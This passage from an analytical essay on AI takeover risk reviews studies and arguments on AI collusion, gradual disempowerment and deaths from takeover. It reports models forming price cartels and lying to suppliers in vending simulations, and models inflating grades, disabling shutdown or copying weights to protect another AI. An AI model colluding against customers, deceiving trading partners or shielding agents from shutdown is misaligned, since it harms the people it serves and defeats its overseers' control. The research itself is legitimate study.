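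The experimenters did 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated that profit was the priority, the two firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, prices were lower. To find out why, the experimenters reset some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Fish and colleagues later found similar results with the newer GPT-5.2.

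Barnett relies on AIs' fear of one another to keep them law-abiding. But in this experiment, fear of retaliation led two AIs to cooperate against their customers, and they didn't need loyalty to each other or even a promise to do so.

A standard model shows why the number of independent parties matters. Suppose $n$ firms sell the same product and share a monopoly profit $\pi$ equally each year. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, and the price war that follows leaves it with nothing. With a discount factor $\delta$, keeping prices high is at least as good if

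$$\frac{\pi/n}{1-\delta} \geq \pi, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

To sustain collusion, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, four need 0.75, and 100 need 0.99. Four families of AIs could therefore collude much more easily than 100 unrelated AIs. AIs might also divide up customers instead of fixing prices, as AI agents did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), an experiment with several products.

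### Running a business for profit

In a test by Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Andon Labs tells the model that only its final bank balance counts. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, but each gets its own score.

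Several Claude models formed price cartels. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 did so in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). This fits Barnett's prediction that developers will correct faults from one version to the next.

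The correction did not extend to other kinds of dishonesty. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. OpenAI's models became more dishonest. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned the most, $15,515 on average, so honest trade could evidently be very profitable in this market. GPT-6 Sol still lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, and it earned $14,428.

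The models also cheated each other. In an Arena game with Opus 5 and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Such broken agreements support Barnett's view that AIs would find it hard to trust one another. A coup might be even harder to coordinate than a cartel, because cartel members can see each other's prices and retaliate the next day, while a plotter betrayed to the police may not get a second chance.

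Barnett's argument works best for AIs with good lawful prospects, but in a competitive economy some AIs will always be failing. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated economy of small businesses run by AIs, many of which went bankrupt. In the simulation, financial pressure could change which tools the AIs chose, and the ways out available to them were often harmful, such as dark-web activity.

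These experiments are fairly good evidence that today's models will break rules for profit when they expect little punishment. They can't show whether an AI would attempt a takeover, because a model could win only a larger balance in a simulation and had no way to disable the police or the courts. Trials with real money have been small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs also worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office.

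### Whether models favour other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models would protect another AI from being shut down. In one scenario, a model graded an AI agent's financial results, which were so bad that an honest grade would lead to the agent's shutdown. Nobody asked the model to protect the agent. All eight models tested protected the other AI in some scenarios, by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown process or copying the other AI's parameters to another server. They did this more often for agents that had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%.

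*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, found the same behaviour in five models, then replaced the AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as often, which suggests they were not acting out of loyalty to AIs as a group. That is reassuring, but an AI that covers for its colleagues is still an unreliable supervisor of other AIs, whatever its reasons.

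Models give slightly more weight to the opinions of other AIs than to those of humans. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, 17.4% when they were labelled as AIs, and 11.8% when they were labelled as humans. Labelling participants by meaningless colour groups had a larger effect. The models adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from their own colour group and 4.2% when it came from the other. Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

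AI agents' favouritism toward their own group seems to depend more on experience than on labels. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups and had them divide points for ten rounds. When agents could keep points for themselves, a group label alone produced only about 2 points of favouritism out of 10. On 11 of 15 OpenAI models, a history of the groups favouring their own members added 3.5 to 8 points, and the agents extended this favouritism to strangers with the same label. When Chen instead showed them a history of equal treatment, the favouritism almost vanished.

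GPT-6 Astra and two recent Claude models divided points evenly in the ordinary games, but Astra took sides after seeing an invented history of strongly divided groups. Chen's results support Barnett's claim that being an AI is not enough to create a common cause. They also suggest that one could develop if AIs spent years watching other AIs favour each other over humans.

### War between AIs

AIs that never unite might fight each other. Barnett has said he is very concerned about this and would fear for his own life in a widespread conflict, which he compares to a third world war with robot armies, nanotechnology and antimatter bombs. He regards such a conflict as a failure of the institutions that keep the peace, and thinks it is misleading to treat it as a generic misalignment problem.

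In Fearon's bargaining model, AIs have the same reason as states to avoid war, but the model includes only the two sides' own losses. Suppose two evenly matched AIs dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A war gives each an even chance of winning the 100, minus the 10 it would lose, so each expects 40. If the war would also kill a billion people, and neither AI needs people or cares about them, each still expects 40, so the deaths give them no additional reason to make a deal.

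AIs at war with each other could kill people without being hostile to them. For example, they might bomb power stations that also supply hospitals. Germany similarly invaded neutral Belgium in 1914 because it was on the way to France. An AI at war would also have a stronger reason to take people's land and energy, since its enemy might otherwise use those resources to build weapons.

A larger number of AIs would find it harder to unite, but more pairs of them could go to war. Four AIs form 6 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of going to war each year, the chance of at least one war in a year would be about 0.6% with four AIs and over 99% with 100. Wars between small AIs would probably do less damage, and other AIs might stop them, much as police stop fights between individuals. A world of many weak AIs under a common authority therefore looks much safer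 for bystanders than one with a few heavily armed rivals.

### When people hold the balance

Rivalry between AI systems protects people best when each side needs human help. Suppose the coalition with more than half of all power wins, and humans have 10%.

| Power of the AI blocs | Could humans decide who wins? |
|---|---|
| 45% and 45% | Yes, either bloc wins with their help |
| 60% and 30% | No, the larger bloc wins alone |
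| 30%, 30% and 30% | No, any two blocs can win without them |

If AI systems formed two rival blocs, humans could decide the outcome only if the gap in power between the blocs were smaller than humans' share of power. With a 10% share, humans could tip the balance even if the blocs were somewhat unequal. With 0.1%, they could do so only if the blocs were almost perfectly matched, and neither bloc could measure its strength precisely enough to know that human help mattered. Even if humans held 10%, a bloc might seize their resources to stop its rival from getting them.

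People are in a much stronger position while they control the computers, the courts and the armies. They can use one developer's models to check another's, reward AIs that report plots, and shut down AIs that join them. An AI considering a conspiracy then risks being reported by its partners and shut down by people. If people lose that control, rival AIs may still restrain each other, but they will have less and less reason to include humans in any agreement they reach.

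## How competition could remove human control without an attack

People could lose control of computers, courts and armies by gradually handing it to AI systems. No AI would have to rebel, because each handover would make some firm richer or some state stronger. Economic integration would then be the source of the danger, since firms and governments that can get what they need from AI systems would no longer need much from people.

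*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of this argument, and its title has become the usual name for the process. Barnett's case against expecting a war of conquest doesn't rebut this argument. He also expects unmodified humans to hold a shrinking share of wealth and influence, and disagrees mainly about how bad that would be.

### Why institutions have looked after people

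Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why they do. The first is that people steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions depend on human work and thought, so even selfish rulers and employers have had to keep other people alive, healthy and reasonably cooperative. A king who starved his peasants, for example, lost his taxes and his army. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

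AI could weaken people's influence over both firms and governments. If AI systems do the work, people lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what firms produce. A government that taxes AI companies can manage without taxes from workers, and one with automated police needn't worry that officers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Politicians might still pass the laws, but AI systems would increasingly draft them, carry them out and explain them to the politicians.

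Culture could change too, as AI systems write more of what people read. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disputes much of the argument but finds this part strong. He notes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. If machines did the work, a belief that made its followers idle or suicidal could spread without making their country poorer.

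States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many of their governments don't depend on taxing ordinary workers and give those workers little say. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so an independent income doesn't force a government to neglect its people, though Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police and army.

Competition makes it expensive to keep people in charge, even for those who foresee the loss of human control. If one bank lets an AI approve loans in seconds and another has a person check each one, the second bank has higher costs and loses impatient customers. Markets and governments also reward some things that harm people, such as addictive products, and AI systems could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

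Losses in one sphere make it harder to resist losses in the others. Workers with little money have often used votes and strikes to win shorter hours and safer factories. Those methods fail if a strike no longer stops production, the companies that pay most of the taxes shape the laws, and AI-written news persuades voters that these changes benefit them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and might eventually be unable to feed themselves.

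*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence alone doesn't meet this definition, since a patient who depends on a surgeon, for example, can still refuse the operation.

### Losing jobs and losing everything else

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Katja Grace (2026), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people should stop treating mass unemployment and extinction as separate worries. Grace assumes that people will build AI that does everything better than they do, turn it into agents that act independently, and fail to give those agents the right goals. People normally get their way by earning, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. More capable agents with other aims would beat them at all of these.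 Grace finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy.

She regards killing everyone as an extreme and unprecedented way to use superior ability, and expects ordinary competition to ruin people even if no AI tries to kill them. She thinks that if people lost only their jobs, the upheaval would be excruciating but probably wouldn't end in extinction. She also accepts that AI that cared about people in the right way could take every job and leave them well off, and that an extremely capable AI could exterminate them before unemployment rose.

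Pensioners have little labour to sell but a great deal of political power, so the link between labour and political power is weaker than Grace suggests. She would presumably reply that pensioners keep their power because other people respect it, and that AIs with their own agendas might not. Her argument then depends mostly on her third premise. An AI that takes all the work from human lawyers but does what its clients ask makes the lawyers poorer without gaining power for itself. In his replies to Davidson, Kulveit makes the more surprising claim that people could lose control even to AI that does what its developers want.

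### The race to delegate

Leaders may contribute to the loss of human control even if they don't want it. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to let AI systems command their forces without waiting for human approval. The payoffs in this example are invented.

| | B keeps human control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 3 each | A 0, B 4 |
| **A delegates** | A 4, B 0 | 1 each |

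This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one Salib and Goldstein used to explain war between humans and AIs, but here both players are human and no AI attacks anyone. Each state does better by delegating, regardless of what the other does, so both delegate and end up with 1 instead of 3. Two firms competing for customers can face the same dilemma.

Davidson replies that states would face this choice repeatedly, which lets them cooperate. Suppose each state holds back until it notices the other delegating, and from then on delegates too. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival notices, $k$ years later, and 1 a year after that. With a discount factor of $\delta$, holding back is at least as good if

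$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq \frac{4(1-\delta^k) + \delta^k}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta^k \geq \frac{1}{3}.$$

A discount factor of 0.34 is enough if the rival notices the delegation after one year, but the states need about 0.80 if noticing takes five years and about 0.90 if it takes ten. Davidson's answer therefore works well when delegation is easy to see, which it may not be. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect subtle losses of control until they have already ceded authority. For example, a general who approves every AI recommendation within two seconds is still formally in command. And if the first state to delegate gained a lead that its rival could never close, it would get 4 every year, and restraint would not be the better choice however patient the states were.

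Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China could also end with neither in control of its AI. Suppose a state that delegates has a probability $r$ of losing control of its AI, and that losing control is worth −10. Delegating while the rival holds back is then worth $4(1-r) - 10r$, which is less than the 3 it would get by also holding back once $r$ is above 1/14, or about 7%. Above about 9%, delegating is the worse choice even if the rival delegates too. With these numbers, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only for governments that think they are unlikely to lose control.

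Firms also have more reason to remove human checks when they have more competitors. Suppose a firm gains 10 by removing the checks and causes 40 in damage, which all the firms in its industry share equally. In an industry of two firms, it would bear 20 of that damage itself, so it would keep the checks. In an industry of twenty, it would bear only 2, so it would remove them, and if all twenty did the same, each would end up 30 worse off. Davidson emphasises that only a few companies and states lead in AI. That makes restraint easier in decisions about which systems to build, but millions of firms will decide whether to keep their human managers.

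### From automated firms to empty fields

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes how such a race could kill people. The story begins with software that advises managers and proves able to manage their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from outside, and its human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

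For a while people do very well, because goods become extremely cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies that human auditors can't follow, and their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Competition law doesn't help, because it is meant to prevent harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from low prices. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people can't live without what they supply. The machines then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

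Critch varies the details to show how little they matter. Engineers might lose their jobs before managers do, or banks might automate themselves instead of being bypassed. In one version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down a single company might achieve little because another could take over its role, so people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

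The story relies on misalignment. Critch says that the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned to reward productive business practices. A fully automated company that served its shareholders would take part in the same trade, but it would have a reason to use up their oxygen only if its own share of the damage was small, as with the twenty firms above. Obedient companies run by humans already contribute to climate change in this way.

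Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman later described a more detailed scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as an example of how everyone could die without anyone intending it. Each step in the scenario requires a separate assumption.

| Step in the scenario | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| By 2026, language models handle business correspondence in many industries | Firms trust them to deal with customers and suppliers |
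| From 2027, humanoid robots become common | Factories can make durable robots cheaply and in huge numbers |
| After debates in 2028 and 2029, some places give robots rights like those of humans | Many people accept that robots are sentient |
| From 2030, robots do nearly all paid work and become the main consumers | Robots keep control of most of what they earn |
| Robots outnumber humans among voters, and AIs hold office | Governments let machines vote, although people can copy them |
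| Solar panels and machinery replace farmland | Governments allow it, and deserts, roofs and the sea don't meet the demand |
| Most people starve | Nobody with enough power chooses to feed them |

The dates look much too early. Critch and Tsimerman suggest that robots might make up 2% of the humanoid figures in big cities. A city of ten million people would then need about 200,000 humanoid robots, more than twelve times Denain and Rivière's estimate of the number made worldwide in 2025. The same events could still happen in the same order, but more slowly.

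The scenario depends more on robots having rights and votes. If human owners kept the robots' earnings, people would remain the main consumers, though perhaps only a few rich people. Barnett's recommendation is therefore one of the steps that lead to starvation in the scenario. The robots pledge to give their earnings to charity, but Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why none of this money buys food for hungry people.

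In this scenario, some people try to regain control by force, and the machines kill them "as pests". The starvation results from lawful land use, much as in the farmland example in the discussion of property, but by then people have lost the votes and money they could have used to change the law.

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimates a chance of around 35% that humanity dies out after losing control of one of the first very capable AIs, and another 50% that it dies out through a gradual process he calls industrial dehumanization, in which people hand the economy over to machines. In the gradual case, he thinks the last humans would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. He expects 1–10% of people to tolerate this process, and thinks it would make them more powerful until AI systems replaced them too. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds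 of colleagues, and suspects that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals.

A small minority could gain a lot of power if it grew richer by automating faster than everyone else. If people who tolerate full automation own 5% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 10%, they will own half of it after about 18 years. Everyone else would have most of that time to tax them or stop them, however. In the comments on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, one reader points out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. The reader thinks it would be harder to get them to agree that extinction was coming and what to do about it. A 50% probability seems far too high for a process that has this many steps and that most people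 would have a strong interest in stopping.

Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve only humans, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful businesses have a commercial interest in keeping people alive. Another commenter doubts this could last, because machines scale up so easily that anything specific to humans would soon be a tiny part of the economy.

### Owners, voters and obedient AI

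Davidson mainly objects that people would still own the machines. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. An owner can let an AI invest without supervision and still keep the profits, so competition doesn't require anyone to give capital to AIs. If AIs did earn wages, competition among copies might keep their pay low, and governments could tax it at over 50%.

Kulveit answered that it is hard to buy a representative share of an economy in upheaval, and that property and taxation both depend on the state, so people would depend on the state continuing to serve them. Someone replying on his behalf noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, apparently as a side effect of rules meant to protect them. Anthropic has since gone public, so anyone with money to invest can now buy its shares.

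Kulveit also doubts that owning something on paper means controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the name of the king, who once had considerable say over how it was spent and now has almost none. One commenter objected that the monarchy lost its power first through violence and then through prudent concessions. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others.

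The same commenter thought persuasion had played some part. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to its privileges, because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. If AIs wrote the best books and argued for giving power to AIs, people might be persuaded in the same way. But AI also makes witty writing cheap to produce, so people who wanted to keep human control could pay for equally entertaining books, and readers might well prefer those.

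Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. He can't see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if their AIs told them the truth. Kulveit thinks such leaders often serve their institutions more than they control them. An AI that served the American state as a whole could leave its officials with nothing to do but sign papers, while one that served the president personally would create a dictatorship.

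Davidson's argument is the stronger one about the fate of humanity as a whole. A president who learned that an AI was about to make the presidency meaningless would have strong reason to change its instructions. Davidson accepts that everyone could lose power even if researchers solved alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If power did become that concentrated, billions of people outside the ruling group would depend on its goodwill to survive.

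### Whether people would notice and resist

Governments sometimes stop profitable activities that hurt people. They phased out leaded petrol, and under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they agreed to phase out the main gases that damage the ozone layer. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that stories of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse, but hardly any protest, political conflict or change of mind that might make them better. He considers it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

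This is a fair criticism of Critch and Tsimerman, because the people in their scenarios start to resist only after they have lost nearly everything. But the companies that made leaded petrol didn't run the civil service or supply everyone's food. In one of Critch's versions, governments can't close the production web without fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Resistance is much more likely to succeed early, when fewer people see a need for it. Jedlička isn't wholly reassured either, because he thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause some of the most serious upheavals.

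Davidson expects a gradual process to leave time for a response. Whether it does depends partly on how firms use AI. According to a model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that combine humans and machines can reduce their human staff smoothly as AI improves. But if some firms employ only people and others use only machines, the all-human firms can disappear suddenly once machines become cheaper. Employment figures would then give little warning, even if AI improved steadily.

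AI could also help people see the danger. Davidson imagines leaders with truthful assistants that explain where current policies lead, and millions of AIs working on alignment. He thinks this makes a long period of mildly misaligned AI unlikely, because nearly aligned AIs would help fix the remaining faults. Later in the same notes he argues the other side. Companies might sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and come to believe their own excuses for doing so. Two countries might also be unable to check each other's AIs, since neither would let a foreign AI inspect its code and training data.

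*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the point about flattery. It examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. A company that trained its models to please users could therefore make the problem worse without intending to.

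Even if all these safeguards failed, people could lose relative power and still survive. Feeding ten billion people at $1,000 a year each would cost $10 trillion, which is a little under a tenth of what the world produces today and less than a thousandth of what an economy a hundred times larger would produce. Competition for land could raise food prices a great deal, but people would starve in such a rich world only if nobody with power was willing to pay to feed them. That could happen if misaligned AIs controlled everything. It is much less plausible if even a few million people still owned large fortunes, since some of them would surely object to mass starvation. The case for gradual disempowerment is therefore stronger than the case that it would end in extinction.

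### Signs of weakening control in 2025 and 2026

Labour-market evidence shows only modest changes so far. In September 2026, Growiec and colleagues described AI's economic effects as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They think this is probably because firms adopt new technology slowly and have to reorganise before they benefit from it. They also cite Minniti and colleagues, who found that AI development lowers labour's share of income across European regions. The disempowerment argument predicts such a decline, but this is still far from an economy that doesn't need workers.

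People are delegating more of their thinking to AI, although the serious cases are rare. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates on personal subjects such as relationships. The potential seems to have grown over time. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) includes a 2025 survey in which office workers who had more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. Collins also notes that statistical predictions have been more accurate than human judgement in some fields since the 1950s, so delegating a decision can be sensible. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference to AI as a problem in itself either.

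They expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later against AIs working alone. Such teams could win business even if their work reflected their human members' values less and less. AI companies may be an early example, since their researchers already rely heavily on AI but, as METR and Google found, remain involved in the work.

Several countries have given assurances that humans will stay in charge of nuclear launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a commitment, and point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating these decisions. Research on military AI still lacks a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and an agreed way to measure it. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to learn how to distinguish helpful AI from AI that displaces human influence, and to identify the thresholds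 beyond which people could not regain that influence.

Some political pressure in the United States has favoured speed over restraint. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. The Trump administration has since promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win the AI race. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States may be helping to make China the rival it fears.

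Choosing not to restrain AI companies is different from being unable to. A government that drops a safety rule to get ahead of China can restore it next year, provided its officials still understand the technology and companies still obey the law. It would be much more worrying if a government tried to take a decision back from AI systems and failed because it no longer employed anyone who knew how to make that decision.

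## How many people would die if AIs took control

AIs could seize control of the world and still leave most people alive. If every restraint had failed, and AIs did not need human workers, fear human armies or benefit from human property law, people's survival would depend mainly on how much the AIs cared about them and how many resources it took to keep them alive.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all living people on average, with around a 25% chance of human extinction. The 50% figure averages outcomes ranging from almost no deaths to everyone's death, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity would probably survive. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

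Greenblatt counts a takeover as extinction if it kills every human within 300 years. He counts it as a death if an AI rewires someone's brain without consent and turns them into a very different person, but not if someone agrees to continue as a digital copy. His estimate leaves out deaths from gradual disempowerment.

### Three ways to die

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
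|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| Killing during the takeover | 5%, if expansion has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people on average, on the same condition |
| AIs that want to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |

Most of the risk of extinction comes from industrial expansion. After a takeover, AIs might build power stations, factories and data centres as fast as they could. This could boil the oceans, and the AIs might break down living things, or eventually the planet, for energy and materials. People would die from losing their habitat, much as animals do when farmers clear a forest.

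A takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, because they would be less sure of winning while many people were still alive. They might also kill people afterwards to protect an incomplete victory, and earlier failed attempts could kill many more. But an AI that temporarily needed human allies would have a reason to limit the killing.

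He thinks AIs are unlikely to want people dead for its own sake. Training data is full of material about humans, so an AI could end up with strange preferences about them, but he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific.

The chances of extinction in the table add up to roughly 23%, close to his rounded figure of 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die. The average is then

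$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51.$$

### What it would cost to spare people

AIs that controlled everything would give up very little by keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay their expansion into space by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, some distant galaxies would move permanently out of reach during the delay. As a rough illustration, an AI that could use its resources for a billion years would lose one twelve-billionth of that time by waiting a month. Greenblatt estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of everything they would eventually control.

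People might survive an AI takeover but lose the world they know. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than housing people in shelters, though probably still less than a billionth of those available. Storing people as digital copies might take a trillionth. An AI that cared only slightly about people might therefore destroy the biosphere and keep the survivors in shelters.

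A low price isn't a reason to pay, as Yudkowsky's example of asking Bernard Arnault for $77 shows. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight reason, either because they cared about people a little themselves or because someone else would reward them for sparing people. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough, which he lowers to 15% because some AIs would care a good deal more than slightly. The chance that AIs have a reason to spare people and act on it is then about

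$$0.85 \times (1 - 0.15) \approx 0.72.$$

He also makes a small allowance for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, which leaves roughly a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people.

The 85% partly reflects the possibility, which sounds like science fiction, that someone else might reward the AIs for sparing people. The AIs might eventually meet aliens who wanted humanity preserved and would give them something in return. Or they might worry that a more powerful civilisation was testing them, by simulating AIs that believed they had defeated their makers and rewarding the ones that behaved kindly. Suppose an AI thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that it was in such a test, and that passing would earn it 1% of what it could get by expanding. Sparing people would then be worth a hundred-millionth of what it could get by expanding, which is ten times what it would give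 up if sparing them took a billionth.

An AI could imagine many kinds of testers, including some who would reward the opposite behaviour, which weakens this reasoning. Greenblatt accepts that the overall effect of such considerations is unclear, and that an AI might ignore them.

### When an AI would not pay

An impatient AI might lose a lot from even a month's delay. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, it would lose about 0.4% of the value of everything it hopes to gain, which is over four million times as much as a billionth. To lose less than one part in a million, it would need a discount factor of about 0.99999. In the earlier example from Thompson's model, an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 was easily patient enough to tax people instead of robbing them, but it would be far too impatient to protect them here.

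According to Redwood Research's notes, impatience also makes a takeover less likely, partly because an AI that wants results soon has more reason to accept a deal with humans.

A race between AIs could also deter them from protecting people. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every year. If only one of them pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with about 94% as much industry as its rival. If they later divide everything in proportion to their industry, its share falls from 50% to 48.6%. If they go to war instead, it might lose everything. Together they would lose almost nothing if both paused, but each would have to trust the other to keep an agreement to do so.

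An AI might also care slightly about people but never act on it. Most people who build a house would prefer not to crush the beetles in the soil, but hardly anyone moves them first. Greenblatt notes that human organisations almost never pursue tiny aims unrelated to their main work, even when those aims require few resources. He thinks AIs carrying out an enormous industrial expansion might be better at this, so he considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

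### Whether an AI would care at all

Greenblatt agrees with the pessimists that everyone would die if AIs had no concern for people and no outside reason to spare them. Nate Soares argued for this in 2023 in *But why would the AI kill us?*, replying to people who thought an indifferent AI would ignore humanity and mine asteroids. He said the AI could use the asteroids and also burn the Earth's plants and animals for energy. If it surrounded the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. He also thought it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to watch them forever in case they built a rival.

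Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares should have compared the amounts at stake. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He considered the energy in living things negligible, and thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself against human interference using much less than a trillionth of its resources. With so little to gain, even a slight preference for or against people would matter more than the resources.

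Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. He thought AIs would probably have messy preferences too, with many possible ways to care a little about the civilisation that made them. He could accept that the chance of an AI caring slightly was as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and thought war among AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

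Despite his title, Soares said he was not arguing with high confidence against humanity getting some small future, though he said this possibility mattered little to him compared with losing the rest of the universe. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected it to replace real people with an improved imitation, which he would count as killing them. He also found it plausible that an AI might store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens.

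Soares and Christiano disagree more about whether an AI with slight concern for people would care about actual living humans than about the resources needed to spare them. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. A reader of Greenblatt's notes made a similar objection and put the chance that AIs would have even a slight reason to spare people at no more than 10–15%. Using 12% instead of 85% in Greenblatt's calculation lowers the chance that people survive the expansion from 72% to 10%. Using Christiano's lower limit of 50% gives about 43%.

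Nobody has a good way to estimate how many people would die if AIs took control. In the replication of the peer-preservation experiments, some models protected a human employee as readily as another AI. This is some evidence that training on human writing leaves a model with concern for people, or at least with habits that resemble concern. It is weak evidence about an AI that has redesigned itself several times and no longer has to deal with humans.

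Greenblatt's figures have changed as well. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which made extinction about 33% likely. He later reduced the first figure to perhaps 20%. This doesn't quite fit with the 25% chance of extinction in his notes, since extinction can't be more likely than the death of more than 99% of people. A difference of five percentage points between such estimates therefore means very little.

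### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, thinks AI will probably kill either relatively few people or almost everyone. His overall forecast, below, includes futures without a takeover.

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| AI kills everyone, or leaves a tiny fraction in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| AI kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people | 8% |
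| AI kills less than 1% of people | 63% |

He concludes that about 89% of people would die on average after a takeover, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. The same result follows if takeovers make up the first two rows and half of humanity dies on average in the second:

$$\frac{0.29 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 0.5}{0.37} \approx 0.89.$$

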